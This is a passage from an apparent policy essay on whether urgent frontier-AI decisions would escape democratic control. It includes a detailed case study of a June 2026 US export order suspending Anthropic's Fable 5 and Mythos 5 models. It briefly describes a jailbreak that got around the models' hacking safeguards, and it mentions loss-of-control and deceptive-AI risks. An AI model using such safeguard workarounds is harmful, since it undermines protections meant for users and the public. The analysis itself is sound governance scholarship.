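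If the government controlled the project from the start, officials would have legal authority but would still depend on its staff to tell them what the systems could do. It is fairly safe to expect that only a few people would make the decisions, but less certain that they would be officials. Officials would be somewhat better for democratic control, because voters can replace the president who appoints them but not a company's chief executive.

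### What spreads power out

Courts are one force working against this concentration of power, and they have ruled against the executive on security matters even when it had strong reasons for secrecy. In 2010 a federal judge found that the National Security Agency had broken the law by wiretapping an Islamic charity without a warrant, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the police for tracking a man's car by GPS without a valid warrant. But the 2010 ruling came six years after the wiretaps. Lawfare's scholars worry that AI agencies could act too fast for a court to stop them, and that people would have to seek compensation afterwards.

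States can regulate AI companies while Congress is deadlocked, which is one reason the Senate's 99–1 vote to preserve that power mattered. They would lose most of it if the federal government took over the leading project, because states generally cannot regulate federal operations.

Allies have some influence through the supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. An ally in that position could demand a say in a project that needed more chips, but it would have much less influence over one that was improving through software alone.

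Leaks are less predictable. The Obama administration used the Espionage Act against leakers eight times in its first term, compared with three times in the previous 92 years, according to Glennon. Edward Snowden still took his documents to reporters in 2013. Prosecution probably deters some people but not everyone, and a person who believed a project might end in disaster would have an unusually strong reason to take the risk. But leaks often come years after the event, and in August even a leak in the sixth week would be too late to affect the decision.

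Disagreement among the officials could work faster than any of these. Participants in RAND's exercise split between racing China and seeking an understanding with it, and real advisers might well do the same. A president who heard both sides would be more likely to notice what the memo had left out. Officials on the losing side would also know which questions Congress should ask, and some might tell a committee chair in time to affect the decision.

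## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two AI models it had released that Tuesday. Within five hours, all customers worldwide had lost access to both. The episode is the closest thing so far to a real test of premise 4, that urgent decisions about AI would fall to a few executive officials. No takeoff was under way and the government did not own the models, but officials thought they had to act at once, and they acted without Congress.

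Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying system. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, so it released it only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Accounts differ on whether officials accepted the launch of Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the Miami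 Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* relays a report that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon was a surprising source for the complaint because it is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

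Officials first tried for about 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler and three White House aides. Someone at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

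The letter arrived at 5.21pm. Lutnick had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that day on President Trump's instructions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Amodei read the letter, realised that it would force the models offline, and called back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that tried Fable 5 about once a minute, and he recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) that the model stopped working at 9.59pm.

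These accounts name eight people on the government's side, and only Trump had been elected to the office he held. Career staff seem to have mattered less than Glennon would expect, since a company executive raised the alarm and political appointees responded within about a day. However, a US official told Axios that the government also ran its own tests.

### The legal authority

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The letter did not forbid access by Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

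Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that he cited two provisions. The first is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The second is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

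It is unclear whether either provision covers what Anthropic was doing. Fable 5's users send questions over the internet and get answers, but never receive the model itself. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover, and in 2016 it stated that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The department's best reply might be that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter also covered Canadians and Britons.

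Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that its legal basis was plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he pointed out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Legislators sometimes pass bills just to clarify a law, but the House seems to have doubted that the department already had this power.

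### The reasons officials gave

The public received four explanations, none in a formal statement of reasons from the department. The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, also said that Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

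On 13 June David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar, said in a post on X that the jailbreak was the reason for the order. He claimed that Amodei had refused to fix it and that the administration had acted reluctantly. The same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic told him that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the order. In July, Kessler would not confirm to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Jassy had raised the matter. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

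These reasons are compatible, since officials might have worried about Chinese spies and seen the jailbreak as their way in. But nobody outside the government could tell which reason was decisive, or what Anthropic would have to do to satisfy officials.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that the jailbreak was trivial and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government, and it thought applying the same standard to everyone would stop all releases of frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

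Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that several could spot the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models the company tried could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The officials' case is harder to assess because they did not publish their tests.

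### Congress and the courts

Four days after the order, Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, had not been briefed on the reasons for it and told CyberScoop he would withhold judgment until he was (*Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, 2026). Angus King, an independent senator, was sceptical because of the administration's known hostility to Anthropic. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, thought officials were right to treat AI hacking as a security issue but did not want the response to hurt American companies or allies.

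On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 Act, which calls for agencies to consult each other and give public notice before the government identifies a technology as subject to control. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

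At the July hearing, after the order had ended, Kessler said that the department had not put the letter through an interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. So the order skipped both the legislature and the usual check within the executive branch.

The only lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It relied on Anthropic's models and had developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and it planned to ask for a temporary block while the case continued, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit. Legion dropped its case after access returned, as its lawyers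 confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether using a model from abroad counts as an export.

### How the order ended

Anthropic engineers met Commerce Department staff in Washington on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. Many more agencies took part in this stage than in the decision to issue the order. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic made further fixes, and agency heads approved them one by one.

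On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and customers could use Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic gave its own account of the settlement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). It had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with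 the official's account that CAISI had found the changes inadequate.

In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the option to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the specific terms of those commitments remain secret. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a public post in which Lutnick described the outcome as the result of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No law requires government approval for an AI model.

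### Two readings of the episode

The table scores the order on five tests. The scores are judgements, and people who trust the officials' account of the risk would probably score the order more generously on the second and fourth.

| Test | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Little more than a day from Amazon's warning to the shutdown | High |
| Stated reasons | A general reason in a private letter, then several others | Low |
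| Prior authorization | A 2018 law on emerging technology that may not cover remote use | Partial |
| Review | No required sign-off by other departments, questions from Congress afterwards, no court ruling | Low |
| Reversibility | Officials lifted the controls after 18 days, but with some lasting costs | Fairly high |

On a favourable reading, the system worked. Officials learned of a possible danger, tried persuasion first, and then used a power that Congress had delegated for new technologies. If they were right about the jailbreak, each day of delay might have helped attackers, and nobody could have taken back what the attackers had learned. An emergency statute would have taken about two weeks, nearly as long as the order lasted. Without the order, a few company executives would have decided alone whether Fable 5 stayed on sale, which would not have been a democratic decision.

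On a critical reading, a handful of officials shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people and never properly explained why. They used a rule about foreign intelligence services to shut it down worldwide, which Lutnick admitted was the aim. They may also have had other motives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, although Sacks denied that the earlier dispute played any part. The Next Web reports that the National Security Agency kept using Mythos while the administration opposed wider civilian access to it.

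The critical reading seems stronger on reasons and review, where officials could have done better without losing time. They could have called Rounds and a few other committee leaders on the Friday afternoon and published an unclassified summary the following week. The favourable reading is stronger on reversibility, since the order held up sales for less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

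Some of the damage outlasted the order. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, lost access in the middle of an evaluation. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. A Japanese lab soon advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", and Lawfare published an argument that the lost trust would be hard to regain.

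For premise 4, the episode is good evidence that a few officials can decide an urgent question about frontier AI without Congress, using an existing law. It is weaker evidence that a fast takeoff would cause this, because AI was moving slowly enough for officials to consult Congress. They acted alone because existing law appeared to let them, and perhaps because they preferred to. If progress had been ten times faster, the same 18 days would have included roughly six months of advances at the actual pace, and the eight days that the House members allowed for a reply would have included nearly three months.

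The decision is also a poor guide to the August one. Lutnick stopped something and could restart it with another letter, while the President in August would be starting something hard to reverse. An export rule would also do little to prevent a handover of research, since a company could comply by letting only Americans run the system.

Outsiders learned most of what they know about the June order because it went to a private company. Anthropic published a statement the same night, its staff talked to reporters, and a customer sued. In a secret government project, the same decision would have been an internal instruction.

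### The year's other executive acts

Ten days before the letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI. It told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

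The letter to Anthropic made that system look less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this a government-mandated preview. A wider release followed in July. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

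In the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators objected that the department and Anthropic had settled their dispute "outside of public view". When they sent the letter on 3 August, they were still asking the administration to explain its current policy on access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

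By autumn the administration had moved towards asking companies to police themselves. On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of each board to oversee the rest. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord is voluntary and suggests only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

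On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due at about the start of February 2027. The force plans to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies, among others, but none of its leaders is a member of Congress.

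Only the June letter forced a company to do anything. The executive branch took all four steps on its own, though, and could drop the voluntary ones as easily as it adopted them. No similar order against another AI model appears to have become public by early December 2026. "Is informed" letters are confidential, so there could be another that neither the government nor the company has revealed. The June letter was impossible to hide because millions of people lost a product they were using.

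## Whether accountability after the fact would be enough

The officials who cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 had to answer for it later. House members questioned one of them, a customer sued, and reporters worked out who had done what. Defenders of strong executives have long thought that officials should act first in an emergency and answer questions afterwards. Premise 5 is that accountability after the fact would not be enough in a fast takeoff.

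### The case for acting first

The classic defence is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke used the word "prerogative" for a ruler's power to act at his discretion for the public good, without a law and sometimes against one. He thought rulers needed it because legislatures do not always sit, because they are usually too large to act quickly, and because nobody can write laws for every accident. For example, the law forbids pulling down an innocent man's house, but someone has to do it to stop a fire from spreading when the house next door is burning.

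Prerogative in this sense lasts only "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled". Members of Parliament in Locke's time travelled by horse, but members of Congress could fly back to Washington within a day or two, and the Constitution lets the president summon them. So in the August case, the recess might justify the president in acting alone for a few days, but not for five weeks.

The fire is also an easier case than most AI decisions. Neighbours can see the flames and judge afterwards whether the house would have burned anyway. Locke relied on this kind of judgement, expecting the good or bad effects of a ruler's use of prerogative to settle any dispute about it. If the effects did not settle it, there was "no judge on earth", and the people could only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance. He expected resistance only once the harm was so great that most people felt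 it. Hardly anyone could judge whether a rival AI project had been six weeks behind, and by the time most people felt the effects of a mistaken handover, it would probably be too late to reverse it.

Locke also repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because later rulers treat those princes' actions as precedent. A president who handled the August decision well would leave the next president with a stronger claim to decide alone.

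Alexander Hamilton (1788) argued in *The Federalist 70* that the United States should have a single president with no council to share his power, because one person would act more decisively, secretly and quickly than a group. But he thought a quick decision in a legislature was "oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement makes members more careful and restrains the majority.

Hamilton's other main argument was that voters know whom to hold responsible when one person decides, while members of a council can each say that the others overruled them. In New York, the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor and the council blamed each other, and the public never learned who was at fault. Hamilton thought that a republic's two best protections against its officials were public opinion and the chance to discover misconduct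 and remove or punish whoever was responsible.

These protections are hard to combine with the secrecy Hamilton also valued, since the public cannot object to a decision it does not know about. His argument also fits premise 4 badly. The premise is that a few officials would decide, and he thought a small group was more dangerous than one person because its members could combine their influence and would be harder for the public to watch. The councils he had in mind had six to twelve members, and news reports connected eight people on the government's side with the June order. That order had the fault he predicted, since officials gave several different reasons for it and outsiders could not tell whose judgement had been decisive, though voters could at least blame the President.

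### Whether voters can restrain a president

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that politics restrains presidents better than law does, and they try to explain how in *The Credible Executive* (2007). They argue that voters would like to give a well-meaning president wide powers in an emergency and deny them to a bad one, but cannot tell the two apart, because a bad president will make the same speeches and outsiders lack the facts to check them. A well-meaning president can prove himself by accepting restrictions that a bad one would find too burdensome. He might appoint members of the other party, let an independent commission investigate, act only with allies or disclose how he reaches his decisions.

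Two of the examples come from the 1940s. President Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy departments, where they could see inside information and raise the alarm if he misused his powers. President Truman consulted Arthur Vandenberg, a powerful Republican senator and former isolationist, whose support made Truman's warnings about the Soviet Union more believable.

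A review from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Stimson and Knox already agreed with Roosevelt about intervening in Europe, so they were unlikely to raise the alarm. Stimson later helped keep the atomic bomb secret from most of Congress. More generally, the review argues that a sincere president can be badly mistaken. In August, the President might honestly believe the new system was safe, but proof of his honesty would not show voters whether he was right.

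A review in Law & Liberty of Posner and Vermeule's 2010 book suggests they could have said more about constant polling. Polls let voters respond within days instead of years, which would be useful in a takeoff, but only if voters had heard about the decision.

The law professor Aziz Huq is more sceptical in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012), a long review of the same book. He points out that elections do not restrain a president in his second term. President Trump is now in his second term. Huq also asks why a president would need the public's trust if neither law nor Congress could restrain him. In 2003, tens of thousands of people marched against the Iraq war without changing the policy. In September 2008, by contrast, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to ask House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for help, because he needed Congress to pass a law. Congress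 also stopped President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay by refusing to pay for it.

Huq concludes that politics and law work together, and that politics is weak by itself. This is discouraging for a takeoff driven by better software, because a government project that improved itself with chips it already had might need little new money or law from Congress. An angry public would then have fewer ways to make the President listen. Huq also notes that a president can win trust by giving up control over a fairly harmless matter, then use that trust to act more freely on a dangerous one. For example, the President could publish every safety test on the models the public uses and say nothing about the secret project.

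### Why reasons should come before the decision

Deliberative democrats such as Gutmann and Thompson argue that officials owe people reasons before a decision binds them. Reasons that officials give afterwards can defend the decision but no longer change it. By then, officials can also choose whichever reason has held up best.

Gutmann and Thompson use the Iraq war to show why even a poor debate beforehand is useful. The Bush administration argued publicly for the war before it began, largely by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. When nobody found the weapons, critics could hold officials to what they had said, so the earlier debate made a better one possible. In the June 2026 case, officials had not committed themselves to one public reason, so critics had no single claim to test.

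In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), William Scheuerman explains why speed threatens this kind of legitimacy. In the liberal tradition, a legislature deserves more authority than the executive because it represents many views and takes the time to hear them. A legislature that hurries to keep up with events risks losing what justified its authority. Scheuerman also thinks power tends to move towards executives, because modern economies and technologies increasingly call for quick responses and executives seem best equipped to act quickly. Executives who want more power therefore have a reason to exaggerate crises or even manufacture them.

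Scheuerman applied the argument to the separation of powers as a whole in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). The IPS Journal draws the bleaker conclusion from it that time pressure produces government by a small group of ruling-party politicians, while parliaments and courts become marginal.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. In 2002 Scheuerman himself wrote that only systematic research could show whether acceleration had increased executive power. In *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal on democracy and speed, Kees van Kersbergen writes that the theory of social acceleration still lacks causal and empirical precision.

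Scheuerman also doubts that executives are always fast or that deliberation is always slow. A modern executive consists of many competing agencies, and even dictatorships can be slow. Legislators no longer need weeks to travel or get news. The June order supports his doubts about the executive. A few officials issued it about a day after Amazon's warning, but lifting it took 18 days, during which several agencies had to approve Anthropic's fixes. The order seems to have come quickly more because few people were involved than because they worked for the executive. A few members of Congress might move almost as fast.

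### When review comes too late

The strongest support for premise 5 comes from irreversibility. The argument has four steps.

1. Review corrects a mistake only if officials can still undo the act, the reviewers still have the power to make them do so, and the facts reach the reviewers in time.
2. In a fast takeoff, each of these becomes less likely the longer the review takes.
3. For some decisions, at least one of them would fail before any review could finish.
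4. Review could not correct those decisions, though it might still punish the people who made them.

If the President approved the handover in August of an election year, voters could respond in November. At ten times today's pace, AI would make two and a half years' worth of progress in those three months. If the approval came in August of an odd-numbered year, voters would have to wait fifteen months for the next congressional election, and AI would make more than twelve years' worth of progress.

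Some decisions pass the test in step 1 much more easily than others.

| Decision | Can officials undo it? | Do reviewers still hold power? | Do the facts reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a model for weeks | Yes, at some cost | Yes | Partly, because the developer and its customers complain |
| Publish a model's weights | No, because people keep copies | Yes, over later releases | Mostly, because anyone can test the model |
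| Use a military lead against a rival | No | Perhaps not | Late, and mostly through the officials who acted |

The argument for acting first is strongest when the action is withholding a model. In June, customers got Fable 5 back, and Congress and the courts kept all their powers. But the quick reversal also cut the review short, because the customer that had sued dropped its lawsuit once access returned. No judge decided whether the order was legal, and officials can still claim the power they used. Locke's warning about precedent seems to apply even though officials reversed the order.

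A government that published a model's weights could not get them back, but researchers could test the model, reporters could ask who approved the release, and Congress could forbid another one. Fast progress might also help a little. At ten times today's pace, the newest systems would be ahead of a published model within five weeks by about as much as they now advance in a year, so defenders using them might be able to contain much of the damage. They would be less able to contain a pathogen that someone had already used the model to make and release.

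Accountability after the fact is hardest when a military lead is at stake. Suppose the President learns that a rival is about to catch up and orders a cyberattack to disable the rival's data centres. If the attack works, voters see a success, and nobody can find out whether the rival would have been dangerous. If the rival retaliates, a hearing cannot undo the attack. Either way, the people who ordered the attack hold the best evidence about the threat.

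Posner and Vermeule list several presidents who misled the public about security matters. They consider deception risky because discovery damages a president's credibility, but the damage comes only after he has acted. In 1960 the Eisenhower administration claimed that a U-2 spy plane lost over the Soviet Union had been doing weather research. The truth came out within days because the Soviets had captured the pilot. A rival whose computers were attacked might have no such proof of who did it, or might prefer to hide how badly it was hurt.

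Reviewers could also lose their power. In the extreme case, officials who no longer need human soldiers or staff could stage a coup. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a slower version, in which elections continue and people keep their formal authority but lose the expertise to challenge what AI systems recommend. In Sahoo's simulation, this takes 15 to 20 years without safeguards. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions and are poor evidence about a real government, but the distinction between holding authority and being able to use it is useful. Members of Congress could have full legal power to reverse the handover in September and still not know how to do it safely.

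Accountability can also work in advance, which weakens the argument that it comes too late for irreversible decisions. Officials who expect to lose their jobs for a bad decision may take more care over it, even if nobody could undo it. Hamilton thought public censure mattered more than legal punishment for this purpose. But the threat works only if officials expect that the facts will come out and that somebody will still be able to remove them. Accountability is therefore a much better deterrent against carelessly publishing a model's weights than against a secret attack.

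Fear of being blamed by voters might push a president to take the larger risk of handing decisions to an AI system. If he refused and a rival pulled ahead, voters would probably blame him at the next election, but if he agreed and people lost control of the system, there might be no next election.

### Whether more people would decide better

Losing prior deliberation would matter less if a few experts made better decisions than a legislature. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to expect the legislature to do better. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and the members judge independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

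Suppose nine officials vote independently on whether to hand research to AI systems, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. Their majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If the 535 members of Congress vote independently instead, and each has only a 55 percent chance of being right, their majority will be right about 99 percent of the time. But if each member's chance falls to 45 percent, the majority will be right only about 1 percent of the time.

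But nearly all members of Congress would rely on the same briefing about the system and the rival, so their judgments would not be independent. If the briefing were wrong, most of them would make the same mistake. Consulting all 535 would therefore add little, except through members who had other information, such as a senator who had asked scientists outside the project how they would test the system for deception.

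The historical evidence is mixed. Huq notes that Congress approved both the removal of the Cherokee from Georgia and the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and that both had broad public support. Prior approval did not prevent either abuse, and presidents acting alone sometimes improved the treatment of racial minorities in wartime. But Kennedy's extra days of discussion in 1962 moved him away from an air strike, and congressional leaders removed a dangerous clause from the 2001 authorization of force.

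Experts should probably have the most say about whether the new system is likely to deceive its makers, but not about how much risk the country should accept, for the reasons Dahl gave. The two questions may also take different amounts of time to answer. Scheuerman points out that deliberation is slow mainly when it involves more than a small group. A dozen legislators with full access to the facts could weigh the risk within a few weeks, though they would represent far fewer views than Congress as a whole.

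### A democratic government in the lead

Even if a few officials made the decisions, it could matter a great deal which country they worked for. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues this in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and he thinks it could keep a dictator in power permanently, because AI systems could watch the whole population and replace the police and soldiers who might otherwise turn against him. He wants the United States to lead China by a year or two, instead of a month or two, so that it has time to deal with safety problems.

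He expects the US government to take charge of the work in some form, and he prefers this to leaving superintelligence to company executives. The government has a chain of command, courts, and checks and balances that have lasted for more than two centuries. He also says he supports democracy partly because he does not know which values are right and trusts societies that can correct their mistakes. His case therefore depends on premise 5 being at least partly false. If nobody could correct the biggest mistakes of a takeoff, a democratic lead would still be valuable, but for fewer reasons.

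Forethought's *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, also from 2024, takes up a narrower question and tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse than several competing ones. It leaves the effect on racing uncertain, since a merged project might gain a longer lead or might provoke China into trying harder. A merged project might also have better security but attract more determined spies. The paper argues more confidently that merging would concentrate power, because several projects can check one another, and competition gives them a reason to sell their systems, so no group gets very far ahead of everyone else.

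Both sides think it would be less safe for an autocracy to lead, but they disagree about whether a single project would leave American democracy strong enough to control the project. Aschenbrenner mostly relies on existing institutions. The Forethought researchers worry that those institutions have never had to restrain a government with such an advantage over its own citizens. Their worry seems justified, because in two centuries courts, legislators and voters have only had to restrain governments that needed a great deal of human help.

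Several advantages of democracy would survive even if legislators and the public had almost no chance to deliberate beforehand. Voters would have chosen the President, and the Senate would have confirmed his cabinet, while an autocrat's officials usually have to please only the autocrat. Voters and senators would probably have been thinking about other issues, though. Courts could still protect a company or a worker who knew enough to sue. Reporters could still publish what they learned, as Bloomberg did with the June letter four days after Anthropic received it. A secret project would give courts fewer plaintiffs and reporters fewer sources, but probably still more than an autocracy would.

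Peaceful turnover may be the most valuable of these advantages. In November 2026, voters gave both chambers of Congress to the party that did not hold the White House. The new members take their seats in January, almost seven months after the order against Anthropic. At ten times today's pace, more than five years of progress would happen during that delay, so turnover would be a poor way to correct a particular decision. But a new government could still stop using a surveillance system or change the instructions of an AI project. Officials who expect to hand such systems to their opponents also have a selfish reason to limit what the systems can do.

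Some parts of democracy would be lost if accountability came only after the fact. Voters who elected a president over the cost of living would not have agreed to let AI systems design their own successors, and their later approval would mean little if the decision could not be reversed. People in other countries would have even less say. British and Canadian customers lost access to Fable 5 without having voted for anyone involved, and a rival country's citizens would have no vote on how Americans used a military lead.

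The conclusion that control by a democratic government would not be democratic control therefore seems right about some individual decisions but too strong about the government as a whole. A president who took an irreversible step in secret would not be under democratic control when he took it. He might still be under democratic control in everything else, as long as he expected to leave office if he lost an election and his successor could take over the systems he had built.

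## Pre-authorization: powers granted in advance

The President in the August case would be under firmer democratic control if Congress had already decided what he could do. With pre-authorization, legislators pass a law while they still have time to argue about it, and officials use the powers later, once a stated condition holds. Congress can debate which condition should trigger the powers, what officials may do with them, what they have to report and when the powers end. In the crisis, officials only have to judge whether the condition holds and how to apply the law.

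Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion before it begins. They point out that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so work that starts after dangerous capabilities arrive would finish too late. They want emergency plans for several scenarios of extreme AI progress, including loss of control and sudden upheaval in the labour market.

The United States has long granted emergency powers in advance, and Congress has usually found them hard to take back. An article from Temple University calls this the "exit problem". Emergency laws set out who can declare an emergency and how, but do much less to settle how it ends.

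### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman tried to design an emergency power that would end by itself (*The Emergency Constitution*, 2004). He expected terrorist attacks to recur and feared that politicians would answer each one with permanent restrictions on liberty. His main example was a power to detain suspects without the evidence that criminal law normally requires.

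Under his plan, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks at most if it had to convene. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority voted to continue it for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require a 60 percent vote, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent.

A president who knows he will soon need the other party's votes has a reason to use his powers sparingly. Legislators who feel they must support him right after an attack can do so then, when their votes make little difference, and refuse later without looking weak. The governing party would also find it harder to campaign as the country's saviour if the emergency could continue only with the opposition's consent.

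Ackerman saw that the rising majorities would also tempt the executive to hide its mistakes. So opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and the executive would have to give those committees all its documents immediately. The committees would decide how much to publish and would report to other legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary. In the United States, most of the seats would go to the party that did not hold the presidency, even if that party controlled Congress.

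South Africa was the first country to write a version of this into its constitution. A simple majority of its National Assembly can approve an emergency and extend it once, but later extensions require 60 percent. Ackerman thought a single increase in the threshold was not enough for a country where the governing party then held 266 of the 400 seats. He also took seriously the objection that creating special procedures for emergencies would tempt officials to use them for moderate ones.

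His plan assumes that danger fades after an attack, but in a fast takeoff it would probably grow from month to month. If each step lasted two months, the first 80 percent vote would come six and a half months after the emergency began. At ten times today's pace, AI would by then have made more than five years' progress.

Requiring rising majorities to renew an emergency power also favours whatever happens when the power lapses. If Congress had allowed the President to hand research to AI systems, 21 senators could eventually end the handover, but they could also end a pause on companies automating their research when the danger was at its worst. Requiring large majorities for going ahead and a simple majority for holding back would make more sense, though anyone who feared a rival more than the technology would want the opposite. Whatever majorities an ordinary statute required, a later Congress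 could change them with another statute.

### The National Emergencies Act

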